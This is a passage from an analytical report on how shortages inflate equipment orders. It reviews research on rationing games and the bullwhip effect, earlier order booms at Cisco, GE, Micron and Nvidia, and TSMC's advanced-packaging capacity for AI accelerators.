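These multiples are probably too high for real equipment. The model lets retailers return surplus stock at no cost, which matters more when lead times are long and demand is strongly correlated. It also holds the lead time fixed, so the multiples exclude the one-off burst of orders when a lead time lengthens.

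### How much inflation researchers have found

The most relevant field evidence comes from chip-making equipment. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers 3,031 orders that one of the largest chipmakers planned to place with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The tools cost $1.4 million each on average. The chipmaker shared its planned orders two years or more ahead, but usually signed firm orders only three to six months before delivery.

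The chipmaker turned 53.2% of its planned orders into firm ones and cancelled the rest. Duplicate orders can't explain the cancellations, because the chipmaker had only one supplier for each tool. But the 47% it cancelled is better read as an upper limit on order inflation than as an estimate of it, because the period includes the end of the dot-com boom, when the chipmaker's real needs presumably fell. The plans were also not legally binding, so they were equivalent to a shared forecast.

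Terwiesch and colleagues also found that each side punished the other. Suppliers delivered later to a buyer that had cancelled on them, especially when they were busy. In an upturn, the estimated delay rose from 19.5 days with no recent cancellations to 91.2 days when the buyer had cancelled 45% of its orders. In a downturn, it rose only from 7.6 to 14.1 days. The buyer cancelled more orders with suppliers that had delivered late. The paper reports this effect as 19 percentage points for each week of lateness, but that seems to misread the coefficient. A logit coefficient of 0.19 means about 5 percentage points per unit of lateness at the sample's average cancellation rate, and the unit appears to be a month.

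In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues (2003) inferred from an equipment supplier's behaviour that it treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, and holding stock as about three times as costly as a delay. The supplier therefore waited before starting work on forecast orders. Waiting makes deliveries later, which gives buyers more reason to inflate their next forecast, so forecasts are likely to be least reliable in the middle of a shortage.

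The first hard evidence of rationing games in the field came from Chinese supermarkets. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) studied daily records from 73 stores supplied by one distribution centre, covering 1,370 days. When the centre's stock of a product was in its lowest tenth, it filled only 36% of orders, compared with 95% at other times. The stores responded by ordering more often, and the chance that a store ordered a given product on a given day rose from 9.6% to 12.8%. This extra ordering raised the measured bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%.

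The distribution centre filled orders in sequence, which gave stores no reason to ask for more than they wanted. The stores wanted the goods early, in case the shelves were empty later. Bray and colleagues write that "the impulse to hoard is not a lie". This kind of hoarding will not show up as cancellations, because the buyer takes the goods and stores them.

Buyers may also hoard when they expect prices to rise. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a supplier switches between two prices. The retailer fills its stock to 100 units when the price is low, then orders nothing until its stock has fallen below 30. A memory buyer that expects prices to keep rising has a similar reason to order early.

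Broader studies found less amplification than the theory might suggest. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) found the effect among US wholesalers, but not in most manufacturing industries and generally not in retail. It appeared in 61 of 75 industries in seasonally adjusted data, but in only 39 in unadjusted data. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) examined 4,689 US companies from 1974 to 2008. Amplification averaged 15.8% of the variability of demand, with a median of 6.7%, and 35% of companies showed none. Amplification was about a third smaller after 1994 than before.

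*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* linked US suppliers to their major customers and found a much larger effect. Across 14,933 paired observations, variability rose by an average of 90% from one company to the next. The difference is probably due in part to method, since an industry total averages out swings at individual companies, and a single company's accounts contain only its own contribution to the effect.

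The lower figures don't establish that shortages inflate orders by only 10 or 20%. Cachon and colleagues measured the goods flowing into an industry, and Bray and Mendelson measured what companies bought. A duplicate order that the buyer cancels before delivery barely affects either measure. The studies also cover decades in which most companies could get what they ordered, so they are good evidence only that order books are not wildly inflated in normal times.

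### Tests an outsider can run

Someone outside the industry can rarely see individual orders, but the causes of inflation leave different traces.

| Cause | While the shortage lasts | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationing game | Orders far above what the buyer could use | Buyers cut or cancel orders quickly |
| Duplicate orders | Claims on several suppliers add up to more than buyers' plans | Cancellations rise while deliveries continue |
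| Lead-time stretch | Orders jump in the same year as the lead time | Few cancellations, but new orders dry up |
| Hoarding | Buyers' stocks grow faster than their use | Buyers run down stock before ordering again |

The most direct check is to follow one year's orders through to delivery. If a supplier with a two-year lead time booked 100 units in 2024, most of them should arrive in 2026. If only 60 do, and the factory did not fall behind, the other 40 were probably inflated orders or cancelled projects. Comparing this year's orders with this year's shipments is much less useful in a shortage, because output limits shipments. The drawback of following orders to delivery is that it is slow, and a test of this year's turbine orders would take six years. Buyers can also hoard equipment after it ships, so a fuller test would check whether they have installed it and are running it.

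The best place to look for hoarding is in buyers' inventories, measured as stock divided by use. If a server maker's memory stock doubles while its output rises by 20%, it holds about 1.7 times as many weeks of supply. But inventories exclude duplicate orders that have not yet arrived, and companies also stockpile for legitimate reasons, as Nvidia has done for Vera Rubin. Cloud companies are harder to check because they generally account for accelerators as equipment, so chips waiting for a building may appear under "construction in progress" rather than inventory.

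A low cancellation rate during a shortage is weak evidence that orders are sound, because a buyer with a surplus place in a queue has little reason to give it up. Deferrals may appear sooner than cancellations, since they let a buyer wait without losing its place. If cancellations rise while the factory keeps shipping at full capacity and customers accept the goods, buyers are probably cancelling duplicate orders. If deliveries fall too, demand itself is probably weakening.

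Resale prices adjust faster than official lead times. If the quoted wait for a chip is still a year but brokers are selling it below list price, some of the queued orders probably don't reflect real demand. A high resale price is less informative. It shows that somebody wants the chip now, but the order book could still be heavily inflated, and the price is weak evidence of needs in three years. Resale markets can also be thin, some contracts forbid resale, and a price may stay high only because hoarders have not started selling.

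To check for duplicate orders, an analyst can add up the orders placed with all suppliers and compare the total with what buyers could use. The analyst can estimate that amount from the number of units buyers' announced plans require, or by comparing orders for parts that have to be used together. If memory orders would fill three million accelerators but packaging orders would cover only two million, up to a third of the memory orders may be surplus, or the memory buyers may have signed longer contracts. Comparing parts fails if buyers have inflated their orders for every part by the same proportion. The figures must also cover the same period and count each customer's demand only once, even if it appears at several steps of the supply chain.

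A supplier's investment is further evidence of whether orders are real, because the supplier can see who placed each order and how those customers behaved in the past. If it spends money on a factory that will take years to pay back, it probably believes much of its order book. But Armony and Plambeck showed that suppliers can be mistaken. A refusal to expand also doesn't prove that the supplier doubts the orders. Cachon and Lariviere found that when a rule rewards inflated orders, a supplier's capacity will look much too small for the orders it receives, even if the supplier chose that capacity sensibly.

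To see how the corrections combine, suppose a supplier booked 150 units last year, when lead times were steady and duplicates rare. This year it books 600, and its lead time rises from one year to two. The stretch formula reduces the 600 orders to a need of about 300 units a year. If buyers' announced plans suggest that a third of the orders are duplicates, the need falls to about 200 a year. On that estimate, the underlying need has grown by about a third even though orders have quadrupled. The estimate of duplicates is the weakest step. If there were none, the need would have doubled, so it is better to report a range of 200 to 300 than a single number.

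### What suppliers do about it

Suppliers lose money when they build for demand that does not exist, so they try to discourage inflated orders. Most research on ways to do this consists of models, and there is little field evidence on how much each method reduces order inflation.

Deposits and cancellation fees raise the cost of a surplus unit. In the rationing example with a 50% chance of shortage, each buyer ordered 250 units. If a deposit doubled the cost of a surplus unit, each would order 125, and if it raised the cost slightly more than threefold, each would order only the 80 it actually needed. But a small deposit may achieve very little as long as places in the queue resell at a profit. Deposits also deter cash-poor buyers more than rich ones, whatever their needs. And they do little about lead-time stretch, because buyers who order further ahead to cover longer lead times plan to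 take every unit.

Some contracts instead restrict changes more tightly as delivery approaches. Lee and colleagues describe one, common in the computer industry in the 1990s, in which the buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later the buyer may change it by up to 30%, and four weeks after that by up to 15%, after which the order is binding. This limits inflation but still allows a lot of it. A buyer that needs 60 units can forecast 100, then cut the figure to 70 and finally to 60.

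When a supplier divides scarce output according to past purchases, buyers have no reason to inflate today's order, because it doesn't affect their share. General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard all used versions of this method. In a companion paper, *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999), Cachon and Lariviere modelled the version car makers call turn-and-earn. Two dealers in separate markets buy from one supplier, first in a period of low demand and then in one that may be busy. The supplier reserves some of its later output for whichever dealer sold more in the first period. If capacity is 100 units and the dealers sold 40 and 30, the dealer that sold more can claim 55 units in a shortage and the other 45.

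A dealer therefore earns half a unit later for each extra unit it sells in the quiet period, so both dealers sell more than they otherwise would. In equilibrium neither gains an advantage, and both earn less while the supplier earns more. The supply chain as a whole benefits if capacity is slightly tight but suffers if it is very tight, and AI hardware is closer to the second case.

Turn-and-earn also moves the inflation from orders during a shortage to purchases before one. An accelerator buyer that expected its supplier to allocate next year's chips based on this year's purchases would have a reason to buy extra now. The supplier would ship those chips and the buyer would pay for them, so comparing orders with shipments would not reveal the excess. Only the buyer's stock or low use of its chips would reveal it. The rule also favours established customers, so a new lab with large needs might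 look like a minor source of demand.

Lee and colleagues recommend that suppliers share information about their own output so that buyers do not panic over imaginary shortages, but acknowledge that this will not settle who gets what in a real one. The supermarket evidence suggests that sharing it could make hoarding worse. Store staff could see the distribution centre's stock on the screen where they placed their orders, and they ordered more often when that stock ran low.

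Checks on end use give the supplier information about the buyer. In the 1990s, Hewlett-Packard, Apple and IBM wrote contracts that gave them access to their resellers' sales data. An accelerator maker could similarly ask for proof that a customer has a building and power for the chips before allocating any. That should catch orders for sites that don't exist and orders for chips bound for a warehouse. It would be less effective against a developer that has a real site but no tenant, or against a buyer that shows the same site to two suppliers.

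Checks may also discourage buyers from exaggerating. In *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, Ren (2003) found that long relationships can sustain truthful forecasts because each side can punish the other for lying. This is more likely when exaggeration is easy to detect, the companies value the relationship and the industry is stable. AI hardware has some long relationships, such as those between Nvidia and its memory suppliers, but the industry is not very stable. Forecasts from a startup that may not exist in three years deserve a larger discount than those from a customer that will need the same supplier again.

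## What earlier order booms turned out to mean

Large order books have preceded both long expansions and sudden collapses. This section compares seven of them, in networking equipment, gas turbines, aircraft engines, memory, graphics chips and AI accelerators. The simplest check in each case is to compare the supplier's deliveries at the peak with its deliveries one and two years later.

### Cisco, 1999 to 2001

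Cisco makes the routers and switches that carry internet traffic. Its sales reached $6.75 billion in the quarter to January 2001, 55% more than a year earlier. Two quarters later they had fallen to $4.3 billion, about what they had been in the quarter to January 2000. Cisco (2001) reported $4.4 billion for the quarter after that.

Cisco's backlog gave almost no warning. Its *Form 10-K* (2001) reports a backlog of $3.40 billion in September 2000 and $2.03 billion a year later, counting only orders due to ship within 90 days. That was just under seven weeks of sales at the first date and six weeks at the second, so the ratio of backlog to sales changed very little. Customers could also cancel without a significant penalty, so the orders were barely binding.

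Some of the orders were duplicates of the kind that Armony and Plambeck modelled. Plambeck thought Cisco's losses would have been much smaller if managers had allowed for the duplicates, according to MHL News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts*. But nobody seems to have published a count of them, and telecom companies were cutting their spending at the same time, so it isn't possible to say how much of the fall each caused.

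In April 2001 Cisco took a charge of $2.25 billion for parts it no longer expected to use, including parts it had promised to buy. Cisco's *Selected Financial Data* accounts for the first $572 million of that reserve. Cisco scrapped $105 million of stock, sold $89 million and used $49 million after all. The other $329 million covered commitments to suppliers, which Cisco settled for $129 million less than it had set aside. The suppliers therefore seem to have accepted about 60 cents on the dollar. Supply commitments like Nvidia's are binding, but a large buyer can probably negotiate them down in a slump.

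The best warning was in the accounts for January 2001, when sales were still near their peak. Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2001) reports these changes over six months:

| | July 2000 | January 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw materials | $145 million | $941 million |
| Finished goods | $496 million | $610 million |
| Inventory turns per year | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Average time customers took to pay | 37 days | 47 days |
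| Financing for suppliers' inventory | $25 million | $645 million |

Cisco was buying parts for growth that had already slowed. Its sales rose only 3.5% in the January quarter, and it acknowledged in its filing that inventories were higher than current sales forecasts required. Nvidia's 2026 accounts show some of the same signs, including slower payment and money for suppliers, but its sales were still growing by about 20% a quarter in the autumn.

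When Cisco (2001) announced the charge, however, its chief financial officer, Larry Carter, blamed a "significant and unexpected drop in customer demand". The company still expected its part of the industry to grow by 30 to 50% a year in the long term.

### US gas turbines, 1998 to 2003

Turbine orders were much firmer than Cisco's, and more of them turned into deliveries. Independent power companies began ordering gas turbines in large numbers around 1998. Annual sales passed 60 gigawatts, compared with a peak of 9 or 10 in the previous boom, according to *Footnote to History*, a page from RICHES, a history archive at the University of Central Florida. Suppliers rationed factory space, and customers had to sign reservation agreements and pay non-refundable deposits.

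GE was the largest supplier. In its results for 2001, GE reported "record demand" and a backlog of $28.9 billion in its power division, 15% more than a year earlier. New orders then fell from $24.5 billion in 2001 to $14.2 billion in 2002, and the backlog fell to $16.7 billion. By the end of 2003 it was $12.5 billion.

GE forecast one year ahead quite well, but not two. Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001) reported that GE's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, told analysts in December 2001 that 90% of the units due in 2002 already had financing and a site. Immelt expected the division's earnings to grow by 20% in 2002, and operating profit rose by 29%. GE was preparing for income to fall by $500 million in the 2003 slowdown, but operating profit fell by $2.2 billion. The two figures may not be on the same tax basis. GE's sales of large gas turbines dropped from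 362 units to 208. At its peak, the backlog was worth about 1.4 years of the division's sales, which is roughly how far ahead GE's forecasts were accurate.

A rough calculation shows how much of the backlog customers cancelled in 2002:

opening backlog + new orders − revenue = 28.9 + 14.2 − 22.9 = $20.2 billion

The actual closing backlog in GE's accounts was $16.7 billion, so about $3.5 billion of orders, or 12% of the opening backlog, disappeared without GE billing for them. Most of the fall in the backlog came from turbine deliveries that were not replaced by new orders. The method is crude because some sales never pass through the backlog, but for 2001 and 2003 it comes within about $0.4 billion of the reported figure.

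The cost of cancelling orders varied a lot, and some buyers with large orders turned firm contracts into something closer to options. GE earned $0.9 billion from termination fees in 2002 and $0.6 billion in 2003, after associated costs. If the $3.5 billion estimate is about right, the 2002 fees were roughly a quarter of the value of the cancelled orders. Calpine, a large power company, paid a much smaller share. GlobalCapital's *Calpine Avoids Turbine Expenditures* reports that the company renegotiated orders for 87 gas turbines and 44 steam turbines, avoiding $3.4 billion of future spending in return for $109 million in cancellation payments. That is about 3%, or 6% counting the whole $207 million charge Calpine took. Calpine also kept credits towards future turbines. Mirant, another power company, cancelled some turbines, put others in a warehouse and secured the right to cancel all the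 rest, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Mirant cancels turbines, expects "significant" charge* (2002).

Even so, the US added an average of 35 gigawatts of generating capacity a year from 2000 to 2005, almost all of it gas-fired, according to the government's energy statistics agency (EIA 2014). But much of it was not needed when it arrived. Combined-cycle plants, the efficient kind that made up most of the new capacity, were meant to run 50 to 70% of the time. In 2003 they ran about 34% of the time, according to EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011). This was partly because gas was expensive and coal and nuclear plants were performing better, so not all of it was foreseeable. A test of whether orders end in delivery would have passed most of these turbines without revealing that the buyers had overestimated demand.

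Comparing the plans with plausible demand would have revealed the excess. Sansom and Schaal's *Why it happened?* reports that in early 2001 power companies planned to add 380 gigawatts to a US fleet of 750, while the industry was growing by 2 to 3% a year. At 3%, the country would have needed about 14 years to grow into the plans, and at 2% about 21. These were plans rather than orders, and developers always abandon some plans, but the gap was far too large for ordinary attrition to explain.

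The reversal began with credit. In October 2001 the US securities regulator announced an investigation of the energy trader Enron, and within six months developers had dropped almost a quarter of the planned capacity. GE's top 20 customers, who accounted for 70% of demand, had asked to reschedule deliveries by December, a month before GE reported its record backlog. In July, GE (2002) forecast that US turbine orders and shipments would fall by 80% or more over two years, and announced 2,500 job cuts.

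### A backlog that held

GE's aircraft engine business faced a severe shock at about the same time. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines flew less and many were reluctant to buy new equipment. Yet its engine backlog rose slightly, from $11.2 billion at the end of 2001 to $11.6 billion a year later. Revenue fell by 1 or 2% in 2002 and by 4% in 2003.

| GE division | Backlog, end of 2001 | Backlog, end of 2002 | New orders in 2002 | Share of product backlog due in 2003 |
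| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | $28.9 billion | $16.7 billion | $14.2 billion | 73% |
| Aircraft engines | $11.2 billion | $11.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 43% |

Engine orders had not boomed beforehand, which is probably the main difference. In 2001 the engine division booked about 5% more in orders than it billed, compared with about 20% for the power division. Its customers were also more varied, and a rise in sales to the US government from $1.9 billion to $2.2 billion in 2002 helped to offset weak commercial demand. Duplicate orders would also be hard to place, because an airline orders engines for particular aircraft, each with its own slot in an aircraft maker's queue.

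This case is useful because the same company reported both backlogs in the same accounts. It is weaker evidence about shortages, because it shows that a long backlog can survive a fall in customers' business, but not that one that had just doubled would.

### Memory, 2017 to 2019

Memory makers did not publish a backlog comparable with GE's, so the evidence comes from prices, customers' inventories and the share of orders suppliers could fill. In 2017 the research firm IC Insights expected DRAM's price per bit to rise by more than 40%, its largest annual increase ever, according to I-Connect007's *Adversarial Relationship of the DRAM User and Producer Continues*. Cloud companies were expanding quickly at the time.

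Micron's data centre sales set a record in the quarter to August 2018, and in its remarks on that quarter the company stressed how closely it worked with its customers. By December, data centre sales were falling. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2019 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2018) attributed this mainly to customers adjusting their inventories, and described some cloud companies as going through a "digestion period" after two years of very strong growth. According to Fox Business' *Understanding Micron's Inventory Problem*, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said customers had chosen to hold more stock than usual while prices were rising. Either Micron had not known how much its customers were holding, or it had not thought this worth mentioning.

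Server memory moved abruptly from shortage to surplus. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Contract Prices to Fall by Over 20% QoQ in 1Q19* (2019) estimated that suppliers could fill 90% of orders in the last quarter of 2018 and 120% in the first quarter of 2019. If output stayed the same, orders must have fallen by 25% between the two quarters (90/120 = 0.75). TrendForce raised its forecast for the first-quarter fall in server memory prices from 15% to more than 20%.

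In March 2019 Micron announced that it would idle 5% of its wafer production, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). Customers were still running down their stocks, but Micron forecast in its *Fiscal Q2 2019 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2019) that growth would resume in the second half of the year. The forecast was about right for volume. Shipments were recovering by the third quarter, although average prices fell another 20% that quarter, according to TrendForce figures published by Evertiq (2019).

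So cloud companies did need more memory over time, and the boom was misleading mostly about timing. The clearest warning was about supply. In 2017 the research firm Gartner predicted a correction in 2019 because memory makers were adding capacity, as CDRinfo's *SSDs and RAM Prices To Crash in 2019* reported. Gartner got the year nearly right but expected prices to decline gradually.

### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

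Twenty years after its write-down, Cisco again had a record backlog. In early 2022 it had $14 billion of products waiting for delivery, 150% more than a year earlier, according to iTnews' *Omicron, semiconductor shortages blow out Cisco's delivery times*. Cisco (2022) later reported records for both product orders and year-end backlog.

This time customers took most of what they had ordered. Cisco's revenue rose by 11% in fiscal 2023, to $57 billion, as parts became available, then fell by 6% in fiscal 2024 while customers installed the equipment they had received. Lead-time stretch explains this pattern well. The backlog had grown by about $8.4 billion in a year, and Cisco could ship that extra amount only once. The orders were sound, but they were a poor guide to demand the following year. The warning sign was that the backlog had grown much faster than sales, which were rising by single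 digits.

Chipmakers had meanwhile tried to protect themselves with contracts that customers could not cancel. Microchip, which makes inexpensive control chips for cars and machines, offered priority to customers who committed to a year of non-cancellable orders. When those customers had too much stock in 2023, Microchip let many of them postpone deliveries. Its annual sales fell from $8.4 billion in fiscal 2023 to $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025. A supplier can enforce its contract, but it will want to sell to the same customer again, and forcing chips on a customer today reduces next year's orders. A non-cancellable order is therefore better evidence of who has the stronger bargaining position than of how much the customer will take.

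Nvidia had placed non-cancellable orders with its suppliers and paid deposits to secure capacity, largely for graphics cards. Demand from gamers and cryptocurrency miners then collapsed. In the quarter to July 2022, Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 44% from the previous quarter. It also took a charge of about $1.3 billion, or about a fifth of its total revenue that quarter, mainly for surplus inventory and supply commitments. Shop and second-hand prices for graphics cards had been falling for months, so the resale test would have worked.

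### AI accelerators in 2023 and 2024

Less than a year after that charge, Nvidia could not make enough accelerators. Many observers suspected that buyers were ordering more than they needed, as they had in earlier shortages. By early 2024, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the wait for an H100, then Nvidia's main accelerator, had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months. If the queue had been full of duplicate orders, customers should have cancelled them then, and sales should have dropped.

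Sales more than doubled instead. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $15.0 billion in fiscal 2023, $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $115.2 billion in fiscal 2025. In the quarter to October 2026 alone, it was almost as much as in the whole of fiscal 2025. Some buyers may well have cancelled or postponed orders, but others bought the supply this freed. Shorter lead times should also have reduced new orders for a while, because buyers no longer had to order as far ahead, so the underlying need must have been growing very fast.

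Nvidia's supply commitments gave almost no sign of this growth. They fell from $17.1 billion in October 2023 to $16.1 billion in January 2024, partly because lead times for some components had shortened. Over the following year, the goods Nvidia sold cost it about $33 billion, twice what it had committed to buy. A reader who treated the commitments as a forecast would have expected a plateau just before revenue doubled. Flat or falling commitments can therefore mislead as much as rising ones.

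The accelerator case doesn't rule out hoarding. Buyers could have installed chips and used them lightly, as the owners of the new gas plants did, and neither Nvidia's revenue nor its lead times would have shown it. But if hoarding had been the main source of demand in 2023, the same companies probably wouldn't have bought so many more chips in each of the next three years.

### How good the record is

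Seven cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and they are not a random sample. Most are well known because something went wrong. People rarely investigate or name an order boom that ends in ordinary deliveries, so this list almost certainly makes collapses look more common than they are. The engine backlog is included because it appears beside the turbine backlog in GE's accounts. The cases are also not independent, since three of them ran into the 2001 downturn, and Cisco, GE and Nvidia each appear twice.

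| Peak of the order boom | First year afterwards | Second year afterwards | Lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networking equipment, 2000 | Sales down by about a third | Still well below the peak | Orders that are free to cancel give no protection; watch stocks of parts |
| Gas turbines, 2001 | Revenue up 13% | Large turbine sales down 43% | Firm orders can be delivered and still exceed what anyone needs |
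| Aircraft engines, 2001 | Roughly level | Down 4% | A backlog built up without a rush can survive a shock |
| Memory, 2018 | Orders and prices down sharply | Shipments recovering | Long-term demand can be real while customers' stocks make the timing wrong |
| Networking equipment, 2022 | Revenue up 11% | Revenue down 6% | Clearing a backlog raises sales only once |
| Graphics chips, 2022 | Gaming revenue down sharply | Still below the peak | Non-cancellable supply orders do not show that customers will come |
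| AI accelerators, 2023 | Revenue roughly tripled | Revenue more than doubled | A shorter wait can mean more supply, and commitments can be too low |

In the first year, deliveries held up or grew in four of the seven cases. In the second year, they clearly did so in only two, aircraft engines and accelerators, though memory was recovering. Orders overstated demand in five cases, were roughly right for aircraft engines, and understated demand for accelerators, judging by Nvidia's commitments.

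In earlier booms, firm orders were a fair guide to what suppliers would deliver over the next 12 months or so, but a much worse guide to whether customers would keep ordering after that. This difference is probably the most useful pattern for someone reading an order book today. Most of the dates that matter for AI in 2028 and 2029 fall in that later period.

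## Reading the queue for advanced chip packaging

The queue for advanced packaging extends mostly about a year ahead, a period over which firm orders were a fair guide in earlier booms. Almost every leading accelerator needs advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of it. An estimate of TSMC's packaging capacity is therefore roughly an upper limit on how many accelerators the industry can make next year. It is much less useful for predicting demand in 2029.

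### What CoWoS does

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of the steps. TSMC first makes an interposer, a wafer-sized layer that carries fine wiring and does no computing itself. It then bonds finished processor dies and HBM stacks side by side onto the interposer with thousands of tiny solder bumps. TSMC fills the gaps, encases the dies in resin and thins the interposer from behind to expose the connections that run through it. TSMC or an outside company then cuts the wafer into modules, mounts each one on a substrate, a small board that links it to the server's circuit board, and tests the result.

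Large accelerators need advanced packaging for two reasons. First, a processor can use its full speed only if data arrives fast enough, and an interposer fits far more wires between the processor and memory than a circuit board can. Second, the machines that print circuits can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, known as the reticle limit, so a larger accelerator has to join several dies. On its October call, TSMC said it was already mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit and was developing versions nine and 14 times the limit.

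The industry counts capacity in wafers a month because the machines process whole wafers, but the number of packages per wafer varies a lot with package size. A five-reticle package covers about 4,300 square millimetres, and about 12 fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer. At 14 reticles, no more than three would fit. Wafer capacity can therefore double while the number of packages grows much less, although each larger package does more computing. Packaging wafers are separate from the N3 wafers that hold the processors, so the two capacity figures should not be added.

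The CoWoS wafer may not last as the unit for measuring packaging capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*, reported that TSMC was speeding up work on CoPoS, a successor that uses rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges. In July, TSMC expected production to be about another year away. Once panels handle a large share of packaging, a count of CoWoS wafers will understate capacity.

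### How TSMC allocates capacity

TSMC starts from its customers' forecasts, then asks the cloud companies that buy from those customers what they expect to need. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said TSMC combines these figures with its own estimate of the market. TSMC doesn't publish the rule it uses to allocate its capacity.

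Prices follow a yearly cycle. TrendForce reported that TSMC began telling customters in September 2025 about price rises due in January 2026, so the main talks probably happen in the autumn. News of changes to the next year's allocations also tends to appear around then, which makes it easy to mistake a routine negotiation for a change in demand.

TSMC has to plan its tool purchases earlier. According to *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, TSMC gave its suppliers an estimate early in 2026 of the packaging tools it would need for all of 2027. The estimate was much larger than the previous year's. Signed orders come later, and the tools arrive at least seven to nine months after that.

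Adding tools is the main way to increase output, because reducing defects would add little. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported in May that more than 98% of packages already worked.

TSMC's capital budget shows only roughly how much it plans to spend on packaging. In July it raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 10 to 20% of that, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, assigned to packaging, testing, mask making and other items together. Wei told analysts that TSMC moves money between wafer production and packaging as bottlenecks appear, and that some now has to go to testing machines, which are also scarce. He gave rising tool prices as the second reason for the increase, so part of the extra money adds no capacity.

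A growing share of the work goes to outside packagers, usually called OSATs (outsourced assembly and test companies). Chen and Chen reported in *TSMC's CoPoS equipment set for mid-2026; overseas suppliers shake up Taiwan firms* that TSMC's orders were spilling over to them by late 2025. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, named ASE as the main beneficiary. Nvidia's agreements with Amkor and SPIL, described earlier, are part of the same shift.

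Outsourcing makes total packaging capacity harder to estimate. Figures for TSMC's own capacity leave out packages that other companies make from start to finish. But some outside packagers do only the last step, mounting TSMC's modules on substrates. Adding their capacity to TSMC's would count the same packages twice.

### Capacity estimates and where they come from

Almost none of the published capacity figures come from TSMC. TechPowerUp reported that in October 2024 the company told investors CoWoS capacity would double in 2024 and again in 2025. According to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls, a year later TSMC declined to give a figure for 2026.

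The most complete series comes from equipment makers, who know roughly how many tools TSMC has asked them to prepare. DIGITIMES published it in July 2026, and the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 carried it as *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The English version, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), attributed the 2027 figure to "market chatter". These are three versions of one report, so they do not corroborate each other.

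The figure of 260,000 wafers by 2028 appeared in September in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of an article in the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. The summary calls the figure TSMC's plan but does not quote the company, so it is safer to treat the figure as a supply-chain report.

| Date | Wafers a month | Original source | Type of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
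| End of 2023 | 15,000 to 18,000 | Worked back from the 2024 figure, using TSMC's statement that capacity would double | Inference from a company statement and a supply-chain report |
| 2024 | Somewhat over 30,000 | Equipment makers, through DIGITIMES | Supply-chain report |
| 2025 | 70,000 | Same | Supply-chain report |
| End of 2026 | More than 130,000, raised from a plan of 110,000 | Same; TechNews also gives 130,000 | Supply-chain reports |
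| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Equipment makers, through DIGITIMES | Supply-chain report |
| End of 2027 | 240,000 to 260,000 | Unnamed optimists in the market, through DIGITIMES | Market expectation |
| By 2028 | 260,000 | TechNews | Supply-chain report, presented as a company plan |

The last two rows may be the same estimate, since both have an upper figure of 260,000 and "by 2028" could mean the end of 2027. If it means the end of 2028, the two estimates are a year apart.

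The past figures are probably about right, since the rise from somewhat over 30,000 to 70,000 fits TSMC's statement that capacity would double in 2025. The forecasts are less certain, but the one that can be checked so far was too low. TSMC planned 110,000 for the end of 2026 and is expected to pass 130,000. Equipment makers don't seem to have exaggerated in this case, though they may like to overstate their future sales.

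Analysts also have to convert year-end capacity figures to yearly averages before comparing them with sales, because capacity grows during the year. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 in 2026, the average was 100,000. If it rises steadily to 200,000 in 2027, that year's average will be 165,000, an increase of 65%; if it reaches 250,000, the average will be 190,000, an increase of 90%.

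This range includes the roughly 75% growth that Nvidia expects in its next fiscal year. The packaging estimates therefore suggest that TSMC is preparing for the growth Nvidia has already announced, with some capacity to spare. They don't show TSMC preparing for a much sharper rise in 2027. Customers may still have asked for one, since TSMC may be unable or unwilling to build that fast.

One figure does look like a sharper rise. In September Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said that TSMC's demand for equipment had risen 90% between the end of 2025 and July, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026). He added that TSMC was building nearly 20 factories at once, compared with four or five in the past, and that this was still not enough.

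Over roughly the same months, TSMC raised the midpoint of its 2026 budget by only 15%. The most likely explanation is that most of the extra equipment is for 2027 and later. But banks don't forecast a 90% increase in TSMC's capital spending for 2027 either. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, put the average forecast at $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion, which is 21 to 45% above the 2026 midpoint. Either the banks are too cautious, or the 1.9 covers several years of purchases, or TSMC does not expect to buy everything on the list. Hou's figure also covers all of TSMC's equipment, so it can't be used to forecast CoWoS capacity.

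### Who gets the capacity

TSMC does not publish its customers' shares, and the public evidence shows the direction of changes better than their size. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September, citing supply-chain sources, that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging. Apple's position probably rests mostly on phone and computer chips, which do not need CoWoS. That leaves Nvidia as by far the largest CoWoS customer.

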